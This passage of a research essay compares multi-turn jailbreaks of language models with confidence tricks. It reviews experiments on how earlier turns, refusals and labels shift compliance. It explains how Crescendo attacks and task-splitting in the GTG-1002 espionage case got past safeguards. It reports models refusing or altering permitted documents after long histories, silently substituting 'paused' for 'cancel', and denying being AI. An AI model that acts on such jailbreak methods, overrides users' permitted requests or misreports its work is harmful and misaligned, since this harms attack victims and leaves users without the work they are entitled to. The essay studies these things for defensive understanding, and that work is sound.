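A further control helps explain this. Jordan also put the final request after an extreme request on a different topic, so that the model had refused something but the user had conceded nothing. On Opus 5, this unrelated refusal raised compliance by 16.8 points and the concession added another 19.7, for a total of 36.5. On Haiku 4.5, the unrelated refusal lowered compliance by 30.5 points and the concession recovered 14.5 of them, for a net loss of 16. Compliance was higher with the concession than with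 the unrelated refusal on all nine models, though by as little as 0.7 points, but a refusal in the history raised compliance on some models and lowered it on others.

All 60 requests followed one template and asked for an opinion, which does little harm. Jordan kept only those that Opus 5 refused at least once in four tries. Jordan also tried the technique on requests from public test sets that six of the models had sometimes refused. It did not significantly increase compliance in any of the six, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. Most of those requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code.

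Jordan suggests that the outcome depends on what the model refused to do. A model that declines to say that a ranking is objective can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself, but if it declines to write dangerous instructions, the same refusal covers a request for shorter ones. This is a kind of consistency, but the evidence for it is indirect because Jordan saw only the models' answers.

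### Refusals persist too

If earlier answers make similar answers more likely, a refusal should make another refusal more likely. Jordan cites a 2025 analysis by Singhania and others of multi-turn attacks in several languages. Attacks succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time when the model's first response was a refusal, instead of 54.7 per cent.

Much of that gap could come from the requests themselves. A model is more likely to refuse a blatant request in the first turn, and such a request would probably fail later anyway. The unrelated refusals in Jordan's experiment are better evidence, because the final request stayed the same. They significantly lowered compliance on five of the nine models, by 11.8 to 30.5 points, but raised it on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. So a refusal often makes a model more likely to refuse the next request. This makes it more plausible that refusals left in the chat made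 Li and colleagues' repeated requests less likely to succeed.

Something similar happens with people. In an experiment described in *To comply or not comply* (1975), researchers asked people to answer 30 survey questions. The share who agreed was 51.9 per cent after a small first request, 33.3 per cent with no earlier request and 21.9 per cent after a large one. The second request came from a different organisation, so it would not have looked like a concession. Without the appearance of a concession, a large first request seems to have made people more likely to refuse the second. Self-perception theory predicts this pattern, since people who refuse may come to see themselves as people who don't take part in surveys.

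### Does a model stand by its own answers?

A person who keeps a promise remembers making it, but an ordinary chat model has only the text of its earlier replies. If the model stays consistent with those replies, it may only be giving extra weight to text labelled as its own.

The persuasion study provides weak evidence that such labels matter. Jordan describes the model's earlier compliance in the commitment test as scripted, so the model had not chosen to give that answer. It still complied with the final request 83 per cent of the time. In the published example of the reciprocity test, instructions for a related substance also appeared before the final request, but the user supplied them. Compliance in that test was only 24 to 31 per cent. However, the two tests differed in other ways, and Meincke and colleagues did not design them for this comparison.

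Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested the effect of labels directly. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas to answer on a scale from 1 to 7. Then they presented each dilemma again with a note saying that the model itself, the user or another AI had previously chosen a position that the model had not favoured. They counted the model as committed if it now gave this position a higher probability than its original favourite.

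The planted position was the same whoever the note attributed it to, and neither model had chosen it. GPT-4o adopted it 91 per cent of the time when it was attributed to the model itself, 44 per cent when it was attributed to the user, and 17 per cent when it was attributed to another AI. DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted it 80, 61 and 49 per cent of the time, respectively.

Much of this effect depended on the word "your". In a smaller test, GPT-4o adopted the position 80.6 per cent of the time when the note began "Note that your previous answer was", but only 13.3 per cent of the time without "your".

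The effect was much weaker on the newer models. GPT-5.4 adopted positions presented as its own only 12 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19 per cent of the time. All five newer models still followed earlier answers labelled as their own more often than those labelled as another AI's, by 5 to 27 percentage points, compared with 31 to 74 for the three older models.

Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original answer to see whether the planted one would survive. On seven of the eight models, the planted answer survived in 26 to 47 per cent of the cases in which the model had adopted it. For GPT-4o, about 24 per cent survived, regardless of whom the note had named. This suggests that a label can make a model more likely to adopt a position without making the position harder to dislodge. But the cases are not quite comparable, because a model that adopts another AI's position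 on a dilemma may have had only a slight preference to begin with, which would make it easier to keep at the new position.

Moral dilemmas have no forbidden answer, but safety training gives a model a strong reason to prefer some answers over others. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) looked at what happens when an earlier answer breaks a rule. They had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The standing instructions mentioned an environmental regulation about certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. After the assistant recommended a supplier, an employee asked it to double-check.

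When asked to double-check, the models kept recommendations that followed the regulation 80 to 100 per cent of the time, but often replaced those that broke it with a certified supplier. If they had simply been standing by their first answers, both kinds should have lasted equally well. One model, GLM 4.7 Flash, did the reverse and tended to keep its violations. For most of the models, an earlier lapse did not lead to another when the user asked a neutral question. However, an attacker doesn't ask neutral questions, and even a request to double-check hints that something may be wrong.

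Okamoto and colleagues also found that a recommendation was more durable if, in the first turn, the assistant had followed the rule despite pressure from the employee. This could be a form of commitment, or the first turn may have selected for cases in which the rule already had the most influence.

### What changes inside the model

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of Llama-3-8B during Crescendo attacks to see how earlier turns affect a harmful answer. They studied five successful conversations in depth.

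1. They ran the model on 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful single exchanges and recorded its activations for every token of the answers, a list of 4,096 numbers each time.
2. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to tell from these numbers whether a token came from a harmful answer. On exchanges of the same kind that they had held back, it was right more than 99 per cent of the time.
3. They took the final, harmful answer from each Crescendo conversation and fed it back to the model, preceded by only the last message, then by the last two exchanges' worth of text, and so on up to the full conversation.
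4. Each time, they counted the share of the answer's tokens that the probe classified as harmful.

In symbols, if the final answer has m tokens and the model sees the last k turns, the measure is

H(k) = (number of tokens the probe classifies as harmful) / m

The answer never changes, so any change in H comes from the text before it. H generally fell as k grew, and in four of the five conversations it dropped sharply between k = 1 and k = 2. After a gradual conversation, the probe rated the answer mostly harmless. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the harmful content, H rose again and the probe rated the same answer harmful.

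Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no single message moves the model's activations into the region that the model associates with harmful requests, so nothing triggers a refusal. They acknowledge that the probe, which was trained only on single exchanges, may be picking up some other difference. Perhaps any long conversation would lower H. Putting unrelated chat of the same length before the harmful answer would be one way to test this.

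They then tested whether it mattered that the earlier replies were marked as the assistant's own. They removed the markers and sent the whole conversation as one user message. For this model, at least, the probe's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked.

Finally, they masked the model's earlier replies, so the final answer could draw on the user's messages but not on those replies. If agreement were essential, H should have risen every time. It rose in some conversations, which suggests that the model's replies had helped to make the final answer look harmless. In others it hardly changed, and the user's questions seem to have been enough.

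These results also help to explain why one defence worked poorly. Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts a model's output when its activations resemble those of harmful text. If h is the original model's activations for a harmful answer and h′ is the retrained model's, the training minimises

max(0, cos(h, h′))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Pushing it to zero moves the model away from the activations it would need to continue, and the answer can break down into nonsense. In earlier tests by the method's inventors, single-message attacks of kinds not seen in training succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time on the model with the circuit breaker and 64.2 per cent on the ordinary model. A gradual conversation may not trigger the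 circuit breaker if it keeps the activations in a region that looks harmless.

### Loyalty or continuation

Labels made almost no difference to Llama-3-8B, which is hard to reconcile with the large effect of the word "your" on GPT-4o. The difference between the models could explain this, but so could the amount of other text. A Crescendo conversation contains several detailed answers, which show what kind of exchange it is regardless of who wrote them. The note in the moral dilemmas contains only a number and a claim about who chose it, so the label is a large part of the information the model has. If the amount of text is the reason, labels should matter most in short conversations.

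The idea that models continue the text fits more of the results than the idea that they keep their word. It fits the rise in compliance after a related answer, the fall after a neutral one, the way one refusal tends to lead to another, and the success of attacks that use histories written by another model. It doesn't easily account for Opus 5, which became more compliant after an unrelated refusal, or for the purchasing assistants that corrected their own violations.

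The two explanations overlap, though. Models learn from human writing, in which people usually stay consistent with what they have already said. A model that continues such text well will often behave like someone who wants to be consistent, and it will do so just as readily when someone else wrote the earlier statements attributed to it.

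## Does a model come to trust the user?

A con artist wins the mark's trust before asking for money, and the harmless opening of a multi-turn jailbreak may serve the same purpose. Whether it does depends on what trust means. In one sense, trusting people means relying on them. This trust grows over a relationship and carries over from one matter to another, so someone who trusts a friend's advice about cars may also lend the friend money. In another sense, trust is only a higher estimate of how likely a request is to be legitimate, given what the other person has said so far. A pharmacist may answer a doctor's question about a dangerous dose without knowing anything else about the doctor.

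The two meanings of trust lead to different predictions about a language model. If a model came to rely on its user, ten friendly exchanges on any subject should make it more likely to grant a risky request. If it only estimates whether the request is legitimate, those exchanges should have that effect only when they bear on the request's purpose.

### How long fraudsters spend on trust

In a romance scam, a fraudster pretends to love the victim and then asks for money. Romance-baiting adds a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. Newspapers often call it pig-butchering, but *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) avoids that name because it dehumanises the victims.

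Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. The insiders included 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. They described three stages: finding and screening victims, weeks or months of daily messages, and the investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent worked on the first two stages. One survivor had posed as a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The job explained why she didn't need the victim's money, and most men wouldn't ask about the details.

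Once a low-level worker has won a victim's trust, a senior specialist takes over and handles the money. The victim trusts a character whose messages several people may have typed. According to *Victim as a Service* (2025), which describes a system for engaging with scammers, some fraudsters never ask for money but lead the victim to ask to invest.

*Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) reviews 50 studies of romance scams and reports that most scams last several months, though a few end within days and some go on for years. These durations cover the whole fraud, including the time after the first request.

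In *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*, Acharya and Holz (2024) surveyed 584 Americans, 20 of whom had been victims of romance-baiting. Seven of the victims said the scammer had spent one or two weeks building trust, five said three or four weeks, two said one to three months, and five said more than three months. The sample of victims is tiny, and nobody in the survey was over 44. Victims' stories on YouTube suggested a build-up of two to four months for frauds that combined romance with investment. But Acharya and Holz counted a story on social media as romance-baiting only if it described a long build-up, so these stories can't show that a long build-up is typical.

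This kind of trust can persist despite evidence against it. *Romance Scams* describes interviews in which most victims found it hard to separate the criminal from the fake identity, even after learning the truth. Most were also more upset about losing the relationship than the money. They had come to rely on someone, and their trust went well beyond judging that one particular request was sound.

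### A week with a human or an AI partner

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could win this kind of trust. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer chatted with two partners over WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that made small typing errors and waited a few minutes before replying. Neither partner attempted a romance, and the researchers didn't tell the volunteers that one partner was an AI.

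On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who completed the study, about ten (46 per cent) installed the AI partner's app and about four (18 per cent) installed the human partner's. The volunteers also gave the AI partner higher trust scores (p = 0.007). The difference was clear on emotional trust and weaker on reliability.

The difference in installations may be due to chance. By an exact test for paired yes-or-no results, two equally persuasive partners would produce a gap this large 3 to 18 per cent of the time, depending on how many people installed both apps. The partners also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool. The volunteers had much more contact with the AI partner, which received 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. The human partners lacked the experience of real scammers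 and did not work under threats, as many scammers do.

In this experiment, the language model was in the con artist's position. A smaller test in the same study is more relevant to how models respond to their users. Gressel and colleagues gave three models the agent's instructions, which told them to play a human character and not to reveal that they were AI systems. The researchers then asked each model five versions of the question "are you an AI?", 20 times each. The models denied it or stayed in character all 300 times. A line in the standing instructions was enough to produce this behavior without any prior relationship.

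### What a stated role adds

Earlier messages can change the apparent purpose of a request. Suppose the publisher of the detective novel in the spoiler example now lets its chatbot discuss the ending, but only with people who have finished the book. One reader says she has finished it and asks about the murderer. A second doesn't say whether he has finished, but his questions mention details from the last chapters. A third chats pleasantly about the weather for ten turns and then asks who the murderer is.

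The first two readers have given the bot some reason to think the rule allows an answer. The third has been friendly, which would matter only if the bot had come to rely on him.

How much a claim is worth depends on who makes it. By Bayes' theorem, which also underlies one explanation of many-shot jailbreaking,

odds that the purpose is honest, after the claim = odds before × (h / d)

where h is the share of honest users who make the claim and d is the share of dishonest users who make it. Suppose 95 per cent of the people who send a certain request have an honest purpose. If 60 per cent of them mention a relevant job and only 20 per cent of the dishonest users do, the mention raises the probability of an honest purpose to 98 per cent. But claiming a job costs nothing. Once attackers learn that it helps, perhaps 90 per cent of them will do it, while many honest users won't bother. If only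 30 per cent of honest users mention a job, the same claim lowers the probability to 86 per cent.

Knowledge of a subject can be hard to fake, but a user can pick it up from the model's own replies. In attacks such as Crescendo, each new message refers to something the model has just written. This makes the user seem familiar with the subject and the request seem like part of the discussion, but it reveals almost nothing about the user's purpose. The model therefore has little reason to treat that familiarity as a sign of good faith.

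Existing experiments mostly favour the view that a model estimates legitimacy over the view that it comes to rely on the user. Jordan's neutral warm-up questions made all nine models less compliant, which is hard to explain if any pleasant exchange builds trust. Removing rapport from the Blueprint attack made little difference to its success. A gradual conversation also made a harmful answer look mostly harmless to Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe, which can be explained without the model having any opinion of the user.

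The strongest evidence that models do come to trust users comes from Meincke and colleagues. In their tests, models complied roughly twice as often when the user claimed a family tie with the model, although kinship is no evidence of a lawful purpose. This looks like an appeal to a relationship, but the relationship was only a claim in a message, with no history behind it. Models may respond to such claims because people in their training text usually help their relatives.

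A direct test would put the same risky request after friendly conversations of different lengths on unrelated subjects. The case for reliance would be much stronger if compliance rose steadily with the length of the conversation, and rose more than it did after dull text of the same length.

### A false role in a real attack

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software with the Claude model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

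The attackers said that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that Claude was taking part in defensive testing. The lie was plausible because security firms do break into their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. An authorised test and a crime can involve the same technical steps. The difference is the owner's consent, which a model usually can't confirm from the text of a request.

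The attackers' software also split each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the instances did not have the context that would have shown what the tasks were for. The software tracked the whole operation and combined the results. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most serious steps.

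Little of this resembles the way a con artist slowly wins a victim's trust. The attackers gave their cover story at the start, and Anthropic describes no period of harmless requests meant to build trust. An instance that received only one small task had little basis for judging the person behind it. The deception produced trust in the narrower sense that each request seemed legitimate.

Anthropic calls role-play the key to the operation, but one case can't show how much the cover story contributed and how much came from dividing up the work. In the experiments on Blueprint, turning a request into a definite piece of work mattered much more than appeals to legitimacy. If the same is true of GTG-1002, dividing up the work may have been at least as important as the false employer. Nearly all the public evidence on the case comes from Anthropic, which could see the traffic on its own service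 but gives no figure for how often Claude refused.

Despite the cover story, the attackers' sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and the company banned the accounts as it found them.

### When the history works against the user

Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, found that a long and cooperative conversation can make a model less willing to do what the user asks. We would expect the opposite if shared history made models rely on their users.

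Yang had six models hold a ten-round conversation with a program that played an executive who had removed a senior technical employee, Alex, four months earlier. In one version, the executive kept saying that the removal had been right. In another, the executive had doubts but tended to return to that view, and in a third, the executive increasingly regretted the decision. At the end of each version, the executive reversed course without giving a reason and asked the model to write a document that carried out the new decision. In the first two versions, the document was an offer to bring Alex back, and in the third, it was an announcement that ruled out Alex's return.

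These requests were permissible. When Yang sent them without earlier conversation, five of the models wrote the document all 130 times. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was no longer available for this check. After the ten rounds, the same five models wrote it in 153 of 225 runs, or 68 per cent.

| Model | Wrote the document after the conversation | Asked for an explanation or a rethink first | Refused outright |
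|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 38 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 2 | 17 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 of 45 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 of 45 | 0 | 0 |

Yang calls this pattern relational schema lock-in. In Yang's account, the assistant infers from the history what the user is like and would normally want, and gives that inference more weight than the current instruction. Of the 49 responses that delayed the document without refusing it, 46 gave reasons specific to this user, and most of those cited the user's earlier statements.

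A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the models, after ten rounds of giving their own assessments and advice, may have been continuing their earlier arguments. Kimi and GLM resisted bringing Alex back far more than they resisted closing the role, which suggests that they also favoured one decision over the other. The reasons a model gives for an answer may not be what produced it. A human assistant might also reasonably ask why an executive had suddenly reversed a serious decision.

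Even when the models wrote a requested document, they didn't always follow the request. Of the 197 documents the six models wrote, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, such as added apologies. In another scenario, a founder who had been discussing a stock market listing decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses contained that email. In 36, the email said the listing was paused or delayed instead, and in the other 45 the model withheld the email.

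Yang then tested how people react to such a substitution, using an assistant with prewritten replies. The 360 participants had to cancel an investment they had earlier recommended to others. In one group of 60, the assistant wrote the cancellation letter they asked for, and 53 sent it. In another group of 60, the assistant wrote a letter that put the investment on hold instead, without pointing out the difference, and 45 sent it. Most of the 45 said afterwards that they wanted to keep the investment on hold, so they may have noticed the change and accepted it. The other 11 said they still wanted to cancel, so they at least seem to have relied on the assistant too much.

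All of these tasks were harmless, so the results don't show how earlier conversation affects requests that models are trained to refuse. They suggest that a long conversation helps the user mainly when the next request fits what came before. A sudden reversal doesn't fit, but an attacker who escalates gradually tries to make each request look like the natural next one.

### What stored memory changes

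Without stored memory, a chat model can't have a relationship with a user that lasts beyond the current conversation. When the software adds saved notes about the user to the model's input, information from last month can affect today's answer.

In principle, this brings a jailbreak closer to a con. A user might mention a false occupation in an innocent chat, and the software might later supply it as background to a riskier request. It would then look like an established fact about the user, with nothing to show that it was never checked. An attacker could also spread the build-up over weeks, so that no single conversation was long enough to look unusual.

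There is little evidence yet on whether this happens. Yang's histories all fitted inside one long conversation, and Yang calls the extension to stored memory plausible but untested. Yang also cites a 2026 study by Shomik Jain and others in which memory profiles could increase sycophancy, models' tendency to agree too readily with users. That is a reason for concern, though agreeing with a user's opinion is different from giving the user forbidden instructions.

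Memory can also make a model more likely to refuse. Yang collected public complaints, including one from an engineering student who needed help choosing electrical parts for an aerospace project. The assistant declined on safety grounds while the student was logged in to an established account, but gave detailed help with the same request when the student was signed out. The saved history may have counted against the student, but ordinary variation between replies could also explain a single case like this.

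### What an attacker can do that a con artist can't

A con artist who makes a mistake has to work to regain trust, because the victim remembers what went wrong. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan found that when a victim starts to doubt them, romance scammers often go back to flattery and affection. They may also try to make the victim feel guilty, threaten to leave, or stop replying for a while. Someone attacking a model can often avoid this work by deleting the refused turn or opening a new chat.

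| Aim | Con artist with one mark | Attacker with one model |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a refusal | Has to win back a person who remembers it | Can often remove it from the history or start again |
| Try several approaches | Gets one continuous relationship | Can run many separate conversations at once |
| Control what the other side has said | Can't give the mark a new memory of his own words | Can write the model's earlier replies, if the service accepts them |
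| Prevent outside advice | Can ask for secrecy and move to a private channel | Can't stop the operator of a hosted service from checking the conversation |
| Hurry the decision | Can stage a crisis that leaves no time to think | Can mention a deadline, which takes no computing time away from the model |
| Prevent a complaint | Can count on shame and fear of the law | Faces no complaint from the model, but the operator may have kept a record |

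Workers in scam compounds hold dozens of conversations at once, but each is with a different person, and an approach that wins over one person may fail with the next. Copies of a model are identical apart from the randomness in their replies, so an attacker can reuse a conversation that works. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) had a program write both sides of conversations, sent each conversation to a model as a single input, and replayed the successful ones unchanged on other models.

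An attacker also doesn't have to build trust by behaving well for ten turns if the service accepts an invented record of those turns.

A con artist has his own advantages, such as being able to reduce the mark's contact with anyone who might see through the story. Romance scammers usually move the conversation from a dating site to a private messaging app, where the site can't monitor it, and many ask the victim to keep the relationship secret. In the abuse reports that Acharya and Holz studied, 1,280 victims described emotional manipulation. Of these victims, 210 reported attempts to isolate them and 260 reported urgency and pressure.

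An attacker on a hosted service can't isolate the model in this way, because the company that runs it can look at the conversation without the user's permission, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. The closest match to the private messaging app is an openly available model that the attacker runs on a private computer, where nobody else is watching. But someone with full control of a model can also retrain it to stop refusing, and would then have no need to deceive it.

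### Who bears the loss

In a con, the person who believes the story loses money. Documented, a New York news site, reports FBI figures for cryptocurrency investment scams, most of which are romance-baiting. Victims lost more than $7.2 billion in 2025 and filed over 61,000 complaints, an average of about $118,000 per complaint. Some victims in the reports Acharya and Holz collected were left in debt. One had borrowed from friends and taken out several loans, and was facing bankruptcy.

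The harm can extend beyond the mark. Many of the people who type the messages are victims of trafficking, and some marks end up moving stolen money for the fraudsters. Still, the purpose of the operation is to take the mark's own money.

A jailbroken model loses nothing. In the GTG-1002 case, the losses fell on the organisations whose systems the attackers entered, none of which had taken part in the conversations with Claude. Other jailbreaks harm the user, for instance when someone in distress talks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice. Some harm nobody, such as the Crescendo test that produced a paragraph containing a swear word. The company that runs the model may lose money or reputation, but it wasn't the target of the deception.

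A con man and an attacker therefore have different kinds of caution to overcome. A mark has good reason to be careful because his own savings are at stake. Norfleet tried to drop out when an official turned him away from the exchange, and the gang had to lower its demands to keep him. The convincer and the weeks of affection are ways of overcoming the mark's concern for himself. A model has no savings to protect, and its caution on behalf of other people comes from its training and its operator's instructions. An attacker only has to find a context in which the model's reply doesn't show that caution.

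A closer human parallel is what security specialists call social engineering, a term Anthropic also uses for the GTG-1002 deception. For example, a caller says he is from the IT department, and an employee gives him a password that opens other people's files. The call may take five minutes. The employee has no affection for the caller and doesn't hope to profit, and the people whose files the caller reads have never spoken to him.

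## Do models have sunk costs or emotions?

If a model makes the same choices as people do after a loss, a jailbreak could exploit that pattern even if the model feels nothing, because the attacker needs only the output. A common objection to comparing jailbreaks with confidence games is that a model has no money to lose and no feelings to play on. This objection combines claims that need separate evidence, since a model might make those choices without an internal state that works like regret, or have such a state and still feel nothing.

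### Why people keep paying

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) illustrates how sunk costs sway people with the example of two friends who have tickets to a basketball game several hours away. On the day of the game, a snowstorm makes the drive dangerous. The ticket money is gone whether or not they go, but the more they paid, the more likely they are to go.

The organisational scholar Barry Staw (1976) studied this tendency with a business exercise. People invested a company's research money in one of two divisions, learned how it had done, and then decided how to invest more of it. They were most likely to keep backing a division when it had done badly and they had chosen it themselves. Staw called this escalation of commitment. Arkes and Blumer (1985) studied sunk costs directly, using similar choices in which only future returns should matter.

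Later studies support the effect but disagree about its cause. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites 1990 work by Garland that found the effect across investments of different sizes, and a 1986 paper by Whyte that explains it by loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) takes about 35 percentage points as the usual size of the effect in people, but warns that such figures summarise very mixed studies. It also mentions pride and anticipated regret as possible causes, so emotion may be part of why sunk costs influence people.

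Fraud victims who keep paying look like an obvious case, but many of them may be reasoning correctly from a false belief. Suppose fraudsters show a victim a fake account balance W and demand a fee f before they release it. If the victim thinks the chance of getting the money is q, paying makes sense when

q × W > f

The money already paid does not appear in this condition. A victim who sees a one in ten chance of receiving a $100,000 balance expects to get $10,000 on average for a $5,000 fee. If sunk costs also mattered, a victim who had already paid more would be more willing to pay again than one with the same balance, fee and estimate of the odds who had paid less.

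Norfleet paid the same swindler twice. He may have risked the second sum because he couldn't accept losing the first, or because he believed he could still recover it, and his story fits either explanation.

The role of emotion is also hard to isolate. Many people described emotional manipulation in the abuse reports that Acharya and Holz collected, but all of them were victims. Measuring how much emotion contributed would require comparing them with people who met the same tactics and stopped paying.

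### A model with a losing investment

Barkett and colleagues ran Staw's exercise on o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. In half of the 2,000 trials, the model played an executive who invested $10 million in one of two divisions, saw the results five years later, and then divided another $20 million between the two. In the other half, it played an executive who had inherited a predecessor's choice. The table gives the average share of the $20 million that went to the division with the original investment.

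| Who chose the division | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own character | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

The people in Staw's study were most likely to keep investing when their own choice had gone badly, whereas o4-mini invested least in that position. Responsibility may not explain the small gap between $4.65 million and $5.18 million, because only the executive who had made the first choice was told that senior management was watching and that the job depended on sound judgement. The exercise also followed Staw's so closely that the model may have recognised it and known the approved answer.

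In a second test, o4-mini advised a vice-president on how to invest. When he wanted to put more money into a failing division, the model did not support him in any of 500 trials.

Two other tests seemed to show strong escalation. In one, two copies of the model discussed the investment for three rounds. They escalated in 46.2 per cent of trials when one copy had the final say, and in 99.2 per cent when they decided as equals. However, Barkett and colleagues report an overall average share for one division of 0.487, while their averages for the two groups, 0.462 and 0.992, would make it about 0.73. They also group this test in their discussion with the ones in which the model behaved rationally, although their abstract presents it as a striking case of escalation.

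In the other test, o4-mini played a finance executive who was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay, and had championed a failing division for more than twenty years. On average, the model gave the division 68.95 per cent of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues compared this with an even split rather than with the model's choices when playing an executive without this backstory. The character's stock options also depended on the division, so he had a selfish reason to support it whatever he had already spent. An actor playing him would probably make the same choice.

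### Do the wider bias studies agree?

Most broader tests of single decisions also find little or no effect. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 pairs of management decisions for each bias. One version of each decision contained the trigger for the bias and the other did not. In its usual form, the score for a pair is

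b = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two answers and k is 1 or −1, depending on the order of the options. A score of 0 means that the trigger made no difference. For example, a shift from 50 to 57 per cent in the expected direction scores about 0.12.

That was GPT-4o's average score for escalation of commitment. It scored about 0.6 for both loss aversion and anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Across all the models, the average score was strongly negative for the disposition effect, the tendency to hold on to losing investments and sell winning ones, so the models tended to do the opposite.

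Huang and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that models recommend continuing failing projects when a prompt mentions sunk costs. A score of 0.12 supports only a weak version of that claim, at least for GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues used the same test items in their own experiments, but their main results combine sunk cost with anchoring and other errors of judgement.

Bose ran a more focused test on gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model. The model had to decide whether to continue a project, with or without a sentence in the prompt about earlier spending. The prompts also varied in whether they named the sunk cost effect, whether the scenario was a textbook case or an invented one, and whether they gave the model an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none. In all 12 combinations, the sentence about earlier spending changed the share of decisions to continue by less than two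 percentage points.

This looks like a clear negative result, but the test may have been too easy. Every prompt said that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. If the model almost always stopped, a slight pull towards continuing would have been hard to detect. Bose also cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro in which sunk-cost effects were weak to negligible in eight models.

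Results from longer tasks are more mixed. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game in which players fill fishing nets with three kinds of sea animal. On each turn they choose among offers of different amounts, so they can keep filling one net even when switching to another would be better. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people did, while other models ranged from very low to very high persistence. A game with many turns resembles a multi-turn jailbreak more than a single business decision does, which is a reason not to generalise too far from the negative results.

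### GPT-4o and the essay about Putin

In people, acting against a belief can change the belief. People whom psychologists ask to write an essay for a position they oppose often like the position better afterwards. The shift is larger, or only appears, when they think they chose the task freely. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own views, which people reduce by changing those views.

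Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried this on GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one on an unrelated statistical topic as a control. It then answered four questions rating Putin. The researchers told it that the questions were a separate task, to be answered from its broad knowledge and not from the essay.

The ratings still moved substantially towards the essay's position. In a first experiment with 150 runs, the average ratings after positive and negative essays differed by 3.8 standard deviations, far more than is usual in such experiments with people.

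A second experiment, with 900 runs, varied whether the model was given a choice. Half of the prompts ordered the model to write a particular essay. The others said that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to the researchers. The table gives the shifts relative to the matching control groups, calculated from the reported averages and measured in standard deviations of all the ratings.

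| Essay | Shift after an order | Shift after a "free choice" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

The shift was larger in both directions when the model had a choice. But about three quarters of it appeared even when the model had no choice, a condition in which people usually change little. Lehr and colleagues accept that part of the effect may come from the essay being in the conversation, since a model tends to continue in the tone of the preceding text. They argue that this can't explain why choice mattered, and conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self.

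The "chosen" essays might simply have been better, so another model, Claude 3.5, rated all 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Adjusting for its ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice.

Their argument against ordinary text prediction is less convincing. The offer of a choice is also part of the conversation, and it changes what a reader would infer about the writer. An essay someone chose to write is better evidence of their opinions than one written under orders. A program that predicts the writer's next answer should therefore treat the two cases differently, even if it has no self to protect.

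One test would be to show GPT-4o the same essays as a person's work, say whether that person chose the topic, and ask what the person thinks of Putin. If choice made a similar difference, inference about a writer's views would be enough to explain the original result. A much smaller difference would support the claim that the model treats its own actions differently from other people's. This second outcome is possible because GPT-4o gave far more weight to answers labelled as its own in Wang and Koch's experiment, though the effect was much weaker in newer models.

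### Looking for an internal cause

A model can also reproduce a human pattern because it has learned about the experiment. Bose tested this with Solomon Asch's classic conformity study, in which actors all give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the length of lines. In the textbook version, gpt-oss-120B gave the group's answer 83.3 per cent of the time when the prompt named the experiment, and never when the prompt described an ordinary task. In some of the answers that matched the group's, it first stated the correct line.

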